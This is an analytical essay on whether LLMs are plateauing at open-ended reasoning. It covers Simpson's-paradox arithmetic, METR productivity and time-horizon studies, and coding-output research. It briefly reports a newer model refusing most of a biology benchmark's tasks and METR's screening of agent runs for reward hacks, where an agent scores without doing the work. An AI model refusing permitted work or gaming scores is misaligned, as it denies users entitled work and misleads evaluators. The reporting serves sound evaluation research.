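# Are large language models reaching a limit on open-ended reasoning? How to tell real progress from more ambitious use

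## What the question is and how today's models work

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then train further to answer questions, reason and act. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. People who use them for demanding work tend to report that the models now finish jobs they would have failed at a year or two ago, but still make mistakes that any regular user recognises. This could mean that progress on open-ended reasoning is coming to an end, or that people have begun to attempt harder tasks. Which explanation is right depends a good deal on how the models acquire their abilities.

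### From predicting text to acting

An LLM processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. During training, developers run it on a passage, compare its probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjust the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make that token a little more probable. The usual penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token, so the penalty is about 0.1 when p = 0.9 and about 4.6 when p = 0.01. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens in a stage called pre-training. To produce text, software picks one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

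Good prediction can require inference, although some sceptics conclude that training a model to predict text only teaches it to parrot. Abram Demski, an AI researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, points to an experiment in which researchers trained an LLM further on only the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then state that the city was Paris, which its new training text never said, and use that fact to answer other questions. Demski grants that the set-up is artificial, since people already knew the answer.

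A network fresh from pre-training continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on example conversations and on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The next stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, matters most for the present dispute. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final number with the known result. Training then shifts the weights so that the kinds of text found in successful attempts become more likely. Developers must supply a way to check answers but not worked solutions, so the model can pick up methods that no person demonstrated. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, described in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* a supply chain of companies that build practice environments for this training, where models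 learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel.

Reasoning text is what a model writes before its answer, such as trial calculations, a plan, or a remark that the last step looks wrong. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so a longer stretch gives the network more computation and a place to keep partial results. Checkable rewards encourage this text because attempts that include some checking and backtracking are more often correct. Patel noted in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Questions about the Future of AI*, from April 2025, that OpenAI's o3 model at its highest setting wrote 43 million words per task on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and wondered what it could have worked out so late in the process. He also raised the possibility, without settling it, that reinforcement learning mostly makes a handful of phrases like "wait" and "let's backtrack" more probable,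 and that the real ability was there from pre-training.

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and this repeats until the model or a person stops it. Colin Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, retells a case from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Fable, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to fix a small fault in a user interface. The agent used a great deal of time and computation to build its own framework for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of styling code. A chatbot of 2023 could have suggested those two lines, but it could not have run the app to see whether they worked.

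In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed. What an agent learns during a job is stored in its context, the text it currently has as input, which Patel compares to short-term memory that the model discards after each use. A new employee may learn from a mistake and do better the next month, but a standard LLM does so only if someone puts a note about the mistake into its context or trains a new version.

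### Two kinds of task

A single-prompt task is one that a model carries out from a single instruction, without further human help. In programming, that might be translating a library into another language so that every existing test still passes. In research, it might be proving or refuting a stated conjecture.

An open-ended task has no fixed answer, and part of the work is deciding what a good result would be. Examples include "Make this app pleasant for first-time users" in programming and, in research, choosing which problem a laboratory should spend the next two years on. Whether a task is open-ended depends on how its result could be judged, not on how the task is handed over, so an open-ended task can still fit in a single prompt, such as "Write an adventure game worth ten hours of somebody's time."

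This distinction reflects how models are trained. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, said in a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that models did well when they had a good feedback loop and struggled more when a task was amorphous or needed a lot of discovery. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) makes a similar distinction. It predicts much stronger short-term performance on large jobs that are easy to check and need few new ideas, and it treats those jobs separately from other programming. The length of a job is therefore a poor guide to how open-ended it is, since a model may translate an enormous amount of code without having to decide what is worth building.

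### Four questions that people run together

Anyone who asks whether LLMs are reaching a limit may be asking any of these:

- Are the models still improving?
- Are they improving on open-ended work?
- Do they produce new ideas?
- Where they fall short, is the gap built in or temporary?

"Built in" here means that the gap follows from how language models work or are trained, so more of the same training would not remove it.

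Evidence that helps answer one of these questions often doesn't help answer another. Researchers can test whether models are improving at all by giving an old model and a new one the same tasks and comparing the results. Scores on standard tests have risen for years, though RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) warned that some of the rise may come from test questions appearing in the models' training data. Even without that problem, exam scores would not measure open-ended work, because an exam needs an answer key and open-ended work doesn't have one.

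Open-ended work also doesn't have to involve new ideas. Most good professional work contains no idea that would surprise a specialist. An architect can design a fine school without advancing architecture, and a model could likewise get steadily better at design or strategy without originating anything. Closed tasks can produce new ideas, too. Proving a stated conjecture is a closed task because the proof is either valid or not, but the proof may contain a method that nobody had thought of.

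The hardest question is whether models have a built-in limit. People tend to conclude that models cannot do something just because they have not done it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a more careful claim when he told Patel in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. If he is right, poor generalisation might cap what an LLM can ever do, or it might only mean that each skill takes far more training than a person would need. His observation is consistent with both, and the difference matters a great deal to a company that can afford the training.

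### How the debate moved

The best-known form of the challenge is Patel's. He asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, why models that had memorised nearly everything people have written down had not made a single discovery by connecting what they knew. Patel argued that a moderately intelligent person with that much in memory would keep noticing connections, such as two facts that together imply a cure. His example was a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency has an effect in the brain resembling what happens in a migraine, which led to a treatment. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprinted the question in February 2025, when it was still unanswered, and Patel asked it again that April. The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, had quipped in 2023 that the models probably had made such discoveries and nobody had asked them, but by 2025 he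 was less sure.

Patel discussed the puzzle with the blogger Scott Alexander and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Alexander answered that people don't connect the facts they know either. English speakers use "happy", "happen" and "perhaps" without noticing that the words share a root until they see them together in an etymology dictionary. He argued that remembering two facts is different from thinking of both at once, and that the number of possible combinations grows far faster than the number of facts. Patel replied that people do find such links, even though they know far less than the models.

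Alexander and Patel both relied on the same arithmetic. A body of N facts contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Alexander uses that number to explain why nobody searches them all, and Patel uses it to argue that humans cannot have found all the good ones. Both points hold, but they don't settle whether a model can tell which pairs deserve attention.

Kokotajlo offered a different explanation, and I think events have been kinder to it.

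He said that pre-training gives a model little incentive to make connections of this kind, and that when an AI fails at something, it is worth asking whether anyone trained it to do it. He admitted that an environment for training scientific discovery would be very hard to build, which Patel took as a reason to expect slower progress.

Cole Wyeth made a harsher version of the argument on LessWrong in February 2025, writing that LLMs had never done anything important. Wyeth said they had proved no theorem that anyone cared about and had contributed "precisely zero novel connections or insights" to any science. When Demski asked readers for counterexamples, Wyeth made the claim unusually easy to test by saying what would count. An LLM would have to produce conceptual knowledge, and proving any open mathematical conjecture would be enough, provided nobody had constructed the conjecture for the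 purpose.

Wiblin (2026) recounts that OpenAI's first reasoning models brought a wave of forecasts with very short timelines in early 2025, but that opinion had reversed by the second half of the year. Mathematicians then began to change their minds. In March 2025, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who has a reputation as a sceptic of AI hype, bet at 3:1 that by 2030 AI would not autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes Litt as now expecting to lose the bet.

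Patel announced on 13 November 2026 that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A main reason was that AI systems had by then settled hundreds of important open questions in mathematics, including a Millennium Prize problem. He treats his old question to Amodei as answered, since joining ideas from distant fields is exactly what the systems now do in mathematics.

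Patel's essay claims less about open-ended work than its headline forecast might suggest. He accepts that progress has gone furthest where results are easy to verify, and he quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that AI research needs it less than mathematics does, because a laboratory mainly wants training methods that measurably work rather than theory for its own sake. His forecast therefore depends on AI research consisting largely of well-defined problems, a premise someone could reject while accepting everything he says about mathematics.

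### Why a user's impression is weak evidence

One reader of the essay, who uses AI at work every day, objected that "this is not what I am seeing at all". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered that he also uses the models daily, and that he had spent a year and a half arguing that their inability to learn limits their usefulness. Both are heavy users and may have been careful, yet they formed opposite impressions.

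People notice that a model has improved only on tasks the previous model failed. Raffel asks whether a model needs to settle research conjectures to give someone a taco recipe, and a person who mostly wants recipes will see a plateau however fast the best models improve. People also give models harder tasks as the models get better, so the visible failure rate can stay the same while ability rises.

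The kind of work matters as much as the amount. Patel told Alexander and Kokotajlo about a senior AI researcher who estimated that the models saved four to eight hours a week in areas the researcher knew well, and about 24 hours in unfamiliar ones. These estimates differ by a factor of three to six, even though they come from one person using the same generation of models. Part of the gap may be real, since a newcomer has more to look up. But a newcomer is also less able to spot a bad answer, and an open-ended task has no test to catch one, so the user's judgement is the only check.

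Hardly anyone knows the whole literature, so an idea can seem new merely because the user hasn't seen it before. Demski retells a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. An LLM explained what was going wrong and proposed a change that worked. The chemist assumed the idea was already online, but searched for it and found nothing. Demski rightly draws only a weak conclusion, because the search might have missed a thesis or an old patent.

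A user can see that an attempt failed but usually can't tell whether the cause was a built-in limit. The model may have lacked a document that a colleague would have had, it may not have been trained on that sort of work, or the task may be beyond anything the method can do. Kokotajlo complained that people have long taken some current failing as proof that the whole approach was doomed, only for new models to overcome it a year or two later. That record is a reason to doubt that a single failure reveals a built-in limit, though it cannot show that new models will overcome every failing.

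## Telling a better model from a harder workload

Someone who switches to a better model and then gives it harder work can see more mistakes than before. A short calculation shows why and suggests a test that anyone who has kept their old tasks can run.

### How a better model can fail more often

Suppose a user sorts their tasks into types. The overall error rate is each type's share of the workload multiplied by the model's error rate on that type, added up over all the types:

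overall error rate = Σ (share of type × error rate on type)

Suppose a user has only two types of task, short and long. The old model gets 5% of the short tasks wrong and 50% of the long ones. The user has learned not to trust it with long tasks, so 80% of the tasks they give it are short and 20% are long. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 50% = 14%.

The new model gets 2% of short tasks wrong and 30% of long ones. The user notices the improvement and assigns it more long tasks, until the mix is 40% short and 60% long. The overall error rate is then 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 30% = 18.8%. The user sees about a third more failures per hundred tasks than before, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

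To separate the two causes, we can calculate the new model's rate on the old mix, which is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 30% = 7.6%. The new model lowered the rate from 14% to 7.6% (a model effect of −6.4 points), and the new mix raised it from 7.6% to 18.8% (a mix effect of +11.2 points). The net effect is the 4.8-point rise that the user experienced.

| | Old mix (80% short, 20% long) | New mix (40% short, 60% long) |
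|---|---|---|
| Old model | 14% | 32% |
| New model | 7.6% | 18.8% |

The user never sees the 32% in the top right corner, because they never gave the old model so many long tasks. It is still the right comparison for someone who wants to know whether the upgrade helps with the work they do now.

The size of each effect depends on which change comes first in the calculation. If the mix changes first, the mix effect is +18 points (from 14% to 32%) and the model effect is −13.2 points (from 32% to 18.8%). The total is +4.8 points in either order. Changing the model first measures its improvement on the old workload, while changing the mix first measures it on the new one, so it makes sense to report both.

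In this example, the user starts to see more failures once long tasks exceed 43% of the workload, when the new model's overall failure rate reaches 14%. Out of 100 tasks, the old model completed 10 long ones and the new model completes 42. But the number of failed long tasks has also risen, from 10 to 18, and users find it hard to forget a long task that fails near the end.

The calculation can mislead if the categories are too broad. Suppose the new model's 30% error rate on long tasks comes from equal numbers of half-day jobs, with a 10% error rate, and week-long jobs, with a 50% error rate. If the user shifts to three week-long jobs for every half-day one, the error rate on long tasks rises to 40%, even though the model hasn't changed. A user who logged tasks only as "short" or "long" would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

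### Running the same tasks on both models

To separate improvements in the model from changes in the workload, evaluators should run the old and new models on the same fixed set of real tasks. This procedure is simple, but many mistakes can spoil it. Evaluators should hide from the grader which model produced each result, repeat each run several times, and log errors by type of task.

People usually build the test set from tasks that frustrated them, which biases the result. If the old model passes a certain kind of task half the time, it would pass about half of its recorded failures on a second try. A set made only of old failures therefore favors any new model, even an identical copy of the old one. The set should contain successes and failures in roughly the proportions in which they occurred.

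Tasks can also leak into training data, a concern RAND raises about standard tests. Private tasks are safer, but if a programmer publishes a bug fix, a later model may train on it and look better at debugging only because it has seen that bug before.

A set of tasks can also become too easy. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, had this problem with the tasks it uses to estimate time horizons, which measure how long a task a model can finish. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), models had nearly saturated even the expanded set by early 2026. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. When two models both pass nearly everything, the test shows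 no difference between them, and a reader may mistake that for a plateau. The owner of the set then has to add harder tasks and run the old model on those too, because otherwise the two models would be compared on different tasks.

Prompts written for an older model can hide a newer model's improvement. A person who has used one model for a year has usually written instructions to work around its weaknesses, such as telling it to stop after each file and wait. A newer model that could have planned the whole job will follow the same instruction. One fix is to run every task twice on each model, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt tuned to that model, and to spend equal effort on tuning for each. The models should also have the same tools and time limits. Companies eventually withdraw old models, so it is worth saving their outputs while the models are still available.

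Sometimes the new model refuses to do the tasks. The biology software company LatchBio compared Anthropic's Fable 5.1 with the earlier Opus 5 over 10,552 runs and found that refusals were the dominant trend. On one benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered 7 of 100 tasks. LatchBio saw better reasoning in some of Fable 5.1's answers, but found a numerical comparison very difficult because the samples had shrunk and the two models had attempted problems of different difficulty. So the mix of tasks a model attempts can change even when the benchmark stays the same. Testers could easily reach opposite rankings depending on whether they count refusals as failures, which measures usefulness, or compare only the tasks both models attempted, which comes closer to measuring ability.

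Hiding the model's name from the grader may not be enough either, because a regular user will recognise a model's habits of phrasing and layout. A simple check is to ask the grader to guess which model wrote each answer. If the guesses are right much more than half the time, the grader could tell the models apart, and any enthusiasm for the new release may have affected the scores.

Repeated runs matter because software picks each token partly at random, so the same model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The number of tasks matters even more. With 100 separate tasks per model, the margin of error on the difference between a 14% and a 7.6% error rate is about ±8.6 points, which is larger than the 6.4-point difference. With 400 tasks, the margin falls to about ±4.3 points. Both margins treat the results as independent, and running the same tasks on both models usually narrows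 them somewhat. Most people judge a new model on far fewer tasks.

The same shortage affects the log of errors by type. Snorkel AI's *Fable 5.1 on Frontier Coding Tasks* compared Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 on the company's own coding tasks. Fable 5.1 was competitive in most categories and more efficient when it succeeded, but it fell short mainly in a few kinds of task, such as building software and managing its dependencies. Snorkel AI treated the category results only as a description of this one set of tasks, because the categories were small and uneven. That seems right, but the breakdown is still useful because people who mostly do those kinds of task now know what to test.

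### What METR learned by letting people choose their tasks

METR's studies of programmers show how quickly people change their workload once they have AI. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers chose their own tasks, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with METR's second round, which began in August 2025 and had 57 developers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. Among the returning developers, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the new recruits, they took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, and METR does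 not trust the central figures.

This happened because the developers had changed which tasks they submitted. When METR surveyed them, 30% to 50% said they were holding some tasks back because they did not want to do them without AI. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty hours by hand. Other developers declined to join. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse.

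The error-rate formula also applies to time savings, and it shows the direction of the bias. If AI halves the time on 50 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If developers hold back half of the tasks where AI helps, 75 remain and the measured saving falls to about 17%. METR (2026) therefore thinks its raw figures are probably a lower bound, but calls them very weak evidence for the size of the gain.

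Some developers also told METR that they attempted different types of task when they had agents, favouring those that AI does well. Others said that their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Both differences make it hard to compare the same work with and without AI. If a developer would never have started a task without an agent, there is no version done without AI to compare it with. The hours the task would have taken by hand also overstate what the developer gained, because they would have spent those hours on something else.

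METR listed several ways to address this problem, including giving everyone the same task. It tried a version of this in a pilot, published on 30 November 2026 as *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster.

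People working with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, which METR reports as a 1.8× speed-up (8 ÷ 4.4). The design removes both of the earlier problems. Participants could not pick tasks that suited their model, and everyone had an AI, so people who dislike working without one had no reason to stay away.

The 1.8 is a ratio of human working times, not of script speeds. It also depends on how progress slows over the day. If most of the easy improvements come in the first few hours, a slightly better result can look like a large saving in time, because the group with the older model spends the whole afternoon on the last few per cent. The measure also counts only active human time, so a model that can work alone for longer gains an advantage that might not appear in total elapsed hours.

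The pilot covered one task and was published as a research note, a format METR describes as unpolished and less reviewed than its other work. The task was also easy to score, since anyone can time a script. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that a newer model helps people more on the same technical job, but it provides little evidence about open-ended work. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on a task like choosing a research direction, where the organisers would first have to agree on how to score the result.

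### What users and buyers report

Most people form their opinion of a new model without any experiment. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison describes three jumps in ability between November 2025 and October 2026. His is one of the more useful such accounts because it records the tasks along with the verdicts.

The November 2025 jump came with Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Willison had not been using the coding agent Claude Code every day, because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, it got most of his daily coding problems right. These were the same kind of problems he had before, so this is close to a fixed workload, but he was the only grader and knew which model he was using.

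Models that Willison calls Fable-class arrived in the summer of 2026. They can solve a problem by brute force if the user defines a goal and provides the tools. In one example, he gave models access to five microphones in a room full of boxes, and they located an annoying beep to within about 40 centimetres. He doesn't report trying the same task with a model from the year before, and part of what changed was that he thought to ask for it.

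His account of games is the most interesting for open-ended work. In August 2026 he asked Fable 5 to build a game about a raccoon heist, and the result played very badly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra made a much better version, but it became dull after about 90 seconds. In September he told an audience that designing a fun game still seemed to need a person. He then took a different game, a strategy game, and told Opus 5.5 to make it much more fun. The model spent 12 hours testing and rebalancing it, and he found the result deeply entertaining.

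The two raccoon games are nearly a fixed-task comparison, but the strategy game was a different genre with a different instruction, and Opus 5.5 was improving an existing game over a very long run. Willison may well be right that the model was better at judging fun. Testing that would require giving the older models the same strategy game, the same instruction and the same 12 hours, then having players choose between the results without knowing which model produced each. A less favorable assessment, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of six models did the research group Epoch AI's own work to the standard it sets for an employee.

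In October 2026, by contrast, *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*, a report from the technology news outlet The Information, described waning interest in the strongest models among developers who build software with them. Developers can lose interest in a model without any change in how well it does a given task, for instance because a cheaper one has become good enough, so their waning interest may not mean that the newest models have stopped getting better.

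Sales data fit the second explanation at least as well. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tests the business scholar Clayton Christensen's idea that a market leader can "overshoot" by offering more performance than most customers can use. It uses about six weeks of figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to around 400 models. Roughly 80% of the text passing through OpenRouter went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% went to models that cost $5 or more. *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026) reports that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, processed 56% of the tokens on a similar service run by Vercel in August 2026. The average price per token there fell by 23.2%.

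Neither service held the task fixed. A token count also gives far more weight to a company that sorts millions of customer emails than to a mathematician with one hard question, and it leaves out people who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. The numbers reflect what developers choose for their work at the prices they face.

The two-type example shows how interest can fall even when models really improve. The new model fails three fewer times on 100 short tasks and twenty fewer times on 100 long ones. If it costs several times as much as the old model, a firm with mostly short tasks may sensibly keep the old one, while a firm with long tasks may switch. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews each major release, gives almost the same advice. Mowshowitz found Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult,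 complex or long tasks, the kind that "raises your ambitions". People who follow this advice will shift their workload towards the tasks on which the model fails most.

### Whether more output means more finished work

If personal impressions are unreliable, one alternative is to count what people produce. Programmers are the obvious group to study, because their tools record every change to the code.

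In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before merging. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. The monthly number per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 to 44.3.

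The company reached that point only in the tenth month. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with use. The researchers compared developers who used AI with colleagues in the same month, to remove anything that affected everyone that month. Their main estimate of the gain from AI is about 1.5×. The exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

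The researchers found little sign that people were gaming the target. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if people had been splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers could not measure what the added code accomplished, and without the company's issue records they could not tell whether the extra bug fixes repaired old faults or new ones introduced by AI.

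Their data contain a real example of the arithmetic at the start of this section. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose to about 1.4 times their former number per developer, while all pull requests rose to about 1.8 times. Developers therefore saw more reverts even though the share of changes that were undone fell. The falling share is only weak evidence of better quality, because faults can take months to show up and the number of new changes kept growing.

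Even with two years of records from hundreds of people, the researchers could not tell whether output rose because the models were better or because people used them more. Three important Anthropic models came out during the study, and the researchers looked for a jump in output after each release. They also tested a made-up release in August 2025, when no new model had appeared, and found as large an effect as for the real ones. Use of the tools was growing so steeply that any date in that period looked like a turning point.

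The kind of work mattered too. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories the company had created since 2022, and by about 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Two engineers at this firm with the same tools and budget could therefore have reached very different conclusions about how good AI had become.

Meanwhile, the company's pull requests grew 3.1× but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5×, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. If people look less closely, they will find fewer mistakes, so complaints about AI code could fall even if the code hasn't improved.

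Evidence from a wider group of organisations is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. In these organisations, the human review rate for AI-written changes is typically about eight percentage points lower than for other changes, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. That suggests another mix effect, in which the people who submit the most AI-written code may be people whose work gets less review in general.

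After a code change is merged, more work remains before a product is finished. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the output of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, from individual lines of code to released software. They matched each developer who adopted AI with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, because too many of the supposed non-users at the time of adoption were using AI privately.

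Developers who adopted the full range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases. Lines of code rose to more than 17 times the previous amount, far outpacing releases, so the increase in code is a poor measure of any improvement customers would notice.

Demirer and his co-authors explain the pattern by the human work that remains at each stage, such as review and deciding when to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, meaning that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage and equal weights shows how strong this is. If A is the amount of AI-assisted code and H is the human effort spent on the next stage, finished output is

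Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with A = H = 1, so that Y = 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays put, Y rises to 1.24. If A becomes infinite, Y still reaches only 1.26. Under these assumptions, a far better code-writing model would barely change the number of releases until it also took over some of the checking, or until people spent more time on it. Flat output is therefore poor evidence that the models have stopped improving.

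The same study looked at whether people use the extra software. The number of new apps grew sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, grew more mildly in Google Play and hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the additional apps may be poor or that people may need time to discover them, but they could not determine which from their data. They also could not observe software that companies build for internal use, where an agent might save a great deal of work without increasing downloads.

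Both studies of programmers ended before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so they can't show whether the newest agents have eased these bottlenecks. Willison's recent experience suggests that they might have for one skilled person working on his own projects. He lists eight releases of his software in three weeks of November 2026 and credits Fable 5.2 with much of the work. But he can decide alone when something is ready, unlike an engineer who needs a colleague's approval.

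Scientists describe a similar shift. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK for a project by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, substantial time spent verifying what AI produced, and a move towards safer questions.

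These are people's own estimates, and METR has found that programmers can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up. The report of a growing backlog is harder to dismiss, because people eager to praise AI would have little reason to invent it. A backlog is also plausible because an LLM can propose ten hypotheses in a minute, while cell cultures grow no faster than before.

Harder requests also need more follow-up. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and more often when a request called for greater expertise, even within the same type of scientific task. A scientist who moves from routine questions to expert ones should therefore expect to correct the model more often, whether or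 not it has improved. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, so many scientists may rarely test a model on the kind of problem where the newest models have improved most.

The time needed to check results also changes what counts as a better model. A researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends four hours drafting each result and four checking it produces five results a week. If a model makes drafting four times as fast, cutting it to one hour, the number rises only to eight. If the researcher can also halve the checking time, it rises to about 13. A small gain in reliability can therefore be worth more than a large gain in speed, but only to someone who has measured the model's error rate on their own kind of task and knows how much checking they can safely skip.

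## Measuring how long a task a model can finish

Running the same tasks on two models shows which is better, but a pass rate of 70% doesn't help someone decide whether to give a model a day's work. METR's time horizon converts such results into hours. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

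### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long it takes people. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agent. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

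An agent then attempts each task six times, starting afresh each time, within token and time limits. Before these runs, METR tries out the agent's tools on a separate, smaller set of tasks, so that a badly configured tool doesn't count against the model. Afterwards, it looks for reward hacks, runs where the agent got the score without doing the work. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

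The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the successes and failures:

p(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to finish a task, p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. Each doubling of task length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by β. The formula uses logarithms of time because an extra hour makes a much bigger difference to a one-hour task than to a forty-hour one.

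To find the 80% horizon, set p to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so β × log2(h/t) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, which gives

80% horizon = h / 2^(1.39/β)

Take an imaginary model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.4. The divisor is about 11, so the 80% horizon is only about 1.1 hours. The rest of its curve looks like this:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 99% |
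| 1.1 hours | 80% |
| 6 hours | 60% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The top row helps explain why METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

Real models show a similar gap between the two figures. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's original results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a β of about 0.56, a somewhat steeper curve than in the example.

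### Which figure to use when delegating

The 50% horizon is a sensible guide when failures are easy to catch. Suppose an agent has probability p of completing a task that would take a person t hours. If briefing the agent and checking its work takes c hours, and a person redoes the job whenever the check finds a failure, the expected human time is c + (1 − p)t. Delegating therefore saves time whenever c is less than p × t. For the 12-hour task in the example, a 50% chance of success is enough to save time if briefing and checking take less than six hours. With good automatic tests, they may take a few minutes.

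The calculation changes when nobody would notice a failure until later. If the agent gets a 1.1-hour task wrong one time in five, and each unnoticed failure takes L hours to repair, repairs take an average of 0.2 × L hours per delegated task. That exceeds the 1.1 hours saved once a repair takes more than about five and a half hours. A mistake in a small change to a payroll system could easily take longer than that to fix, so even the 80% horizon can overstate how long a task is worth delegating in such work.

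Two people could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same model can do a day's work. A programmer with a thorough test suite would use the 12-hour figure, while an accountant who has to trust the output would use 1.1 hours or less.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they write code in one go and look up less. When Willison left Opus 5.5 to improve a strategy game for 12 hours, that was machine time, so it can't be compared with a 12-hour horizon.

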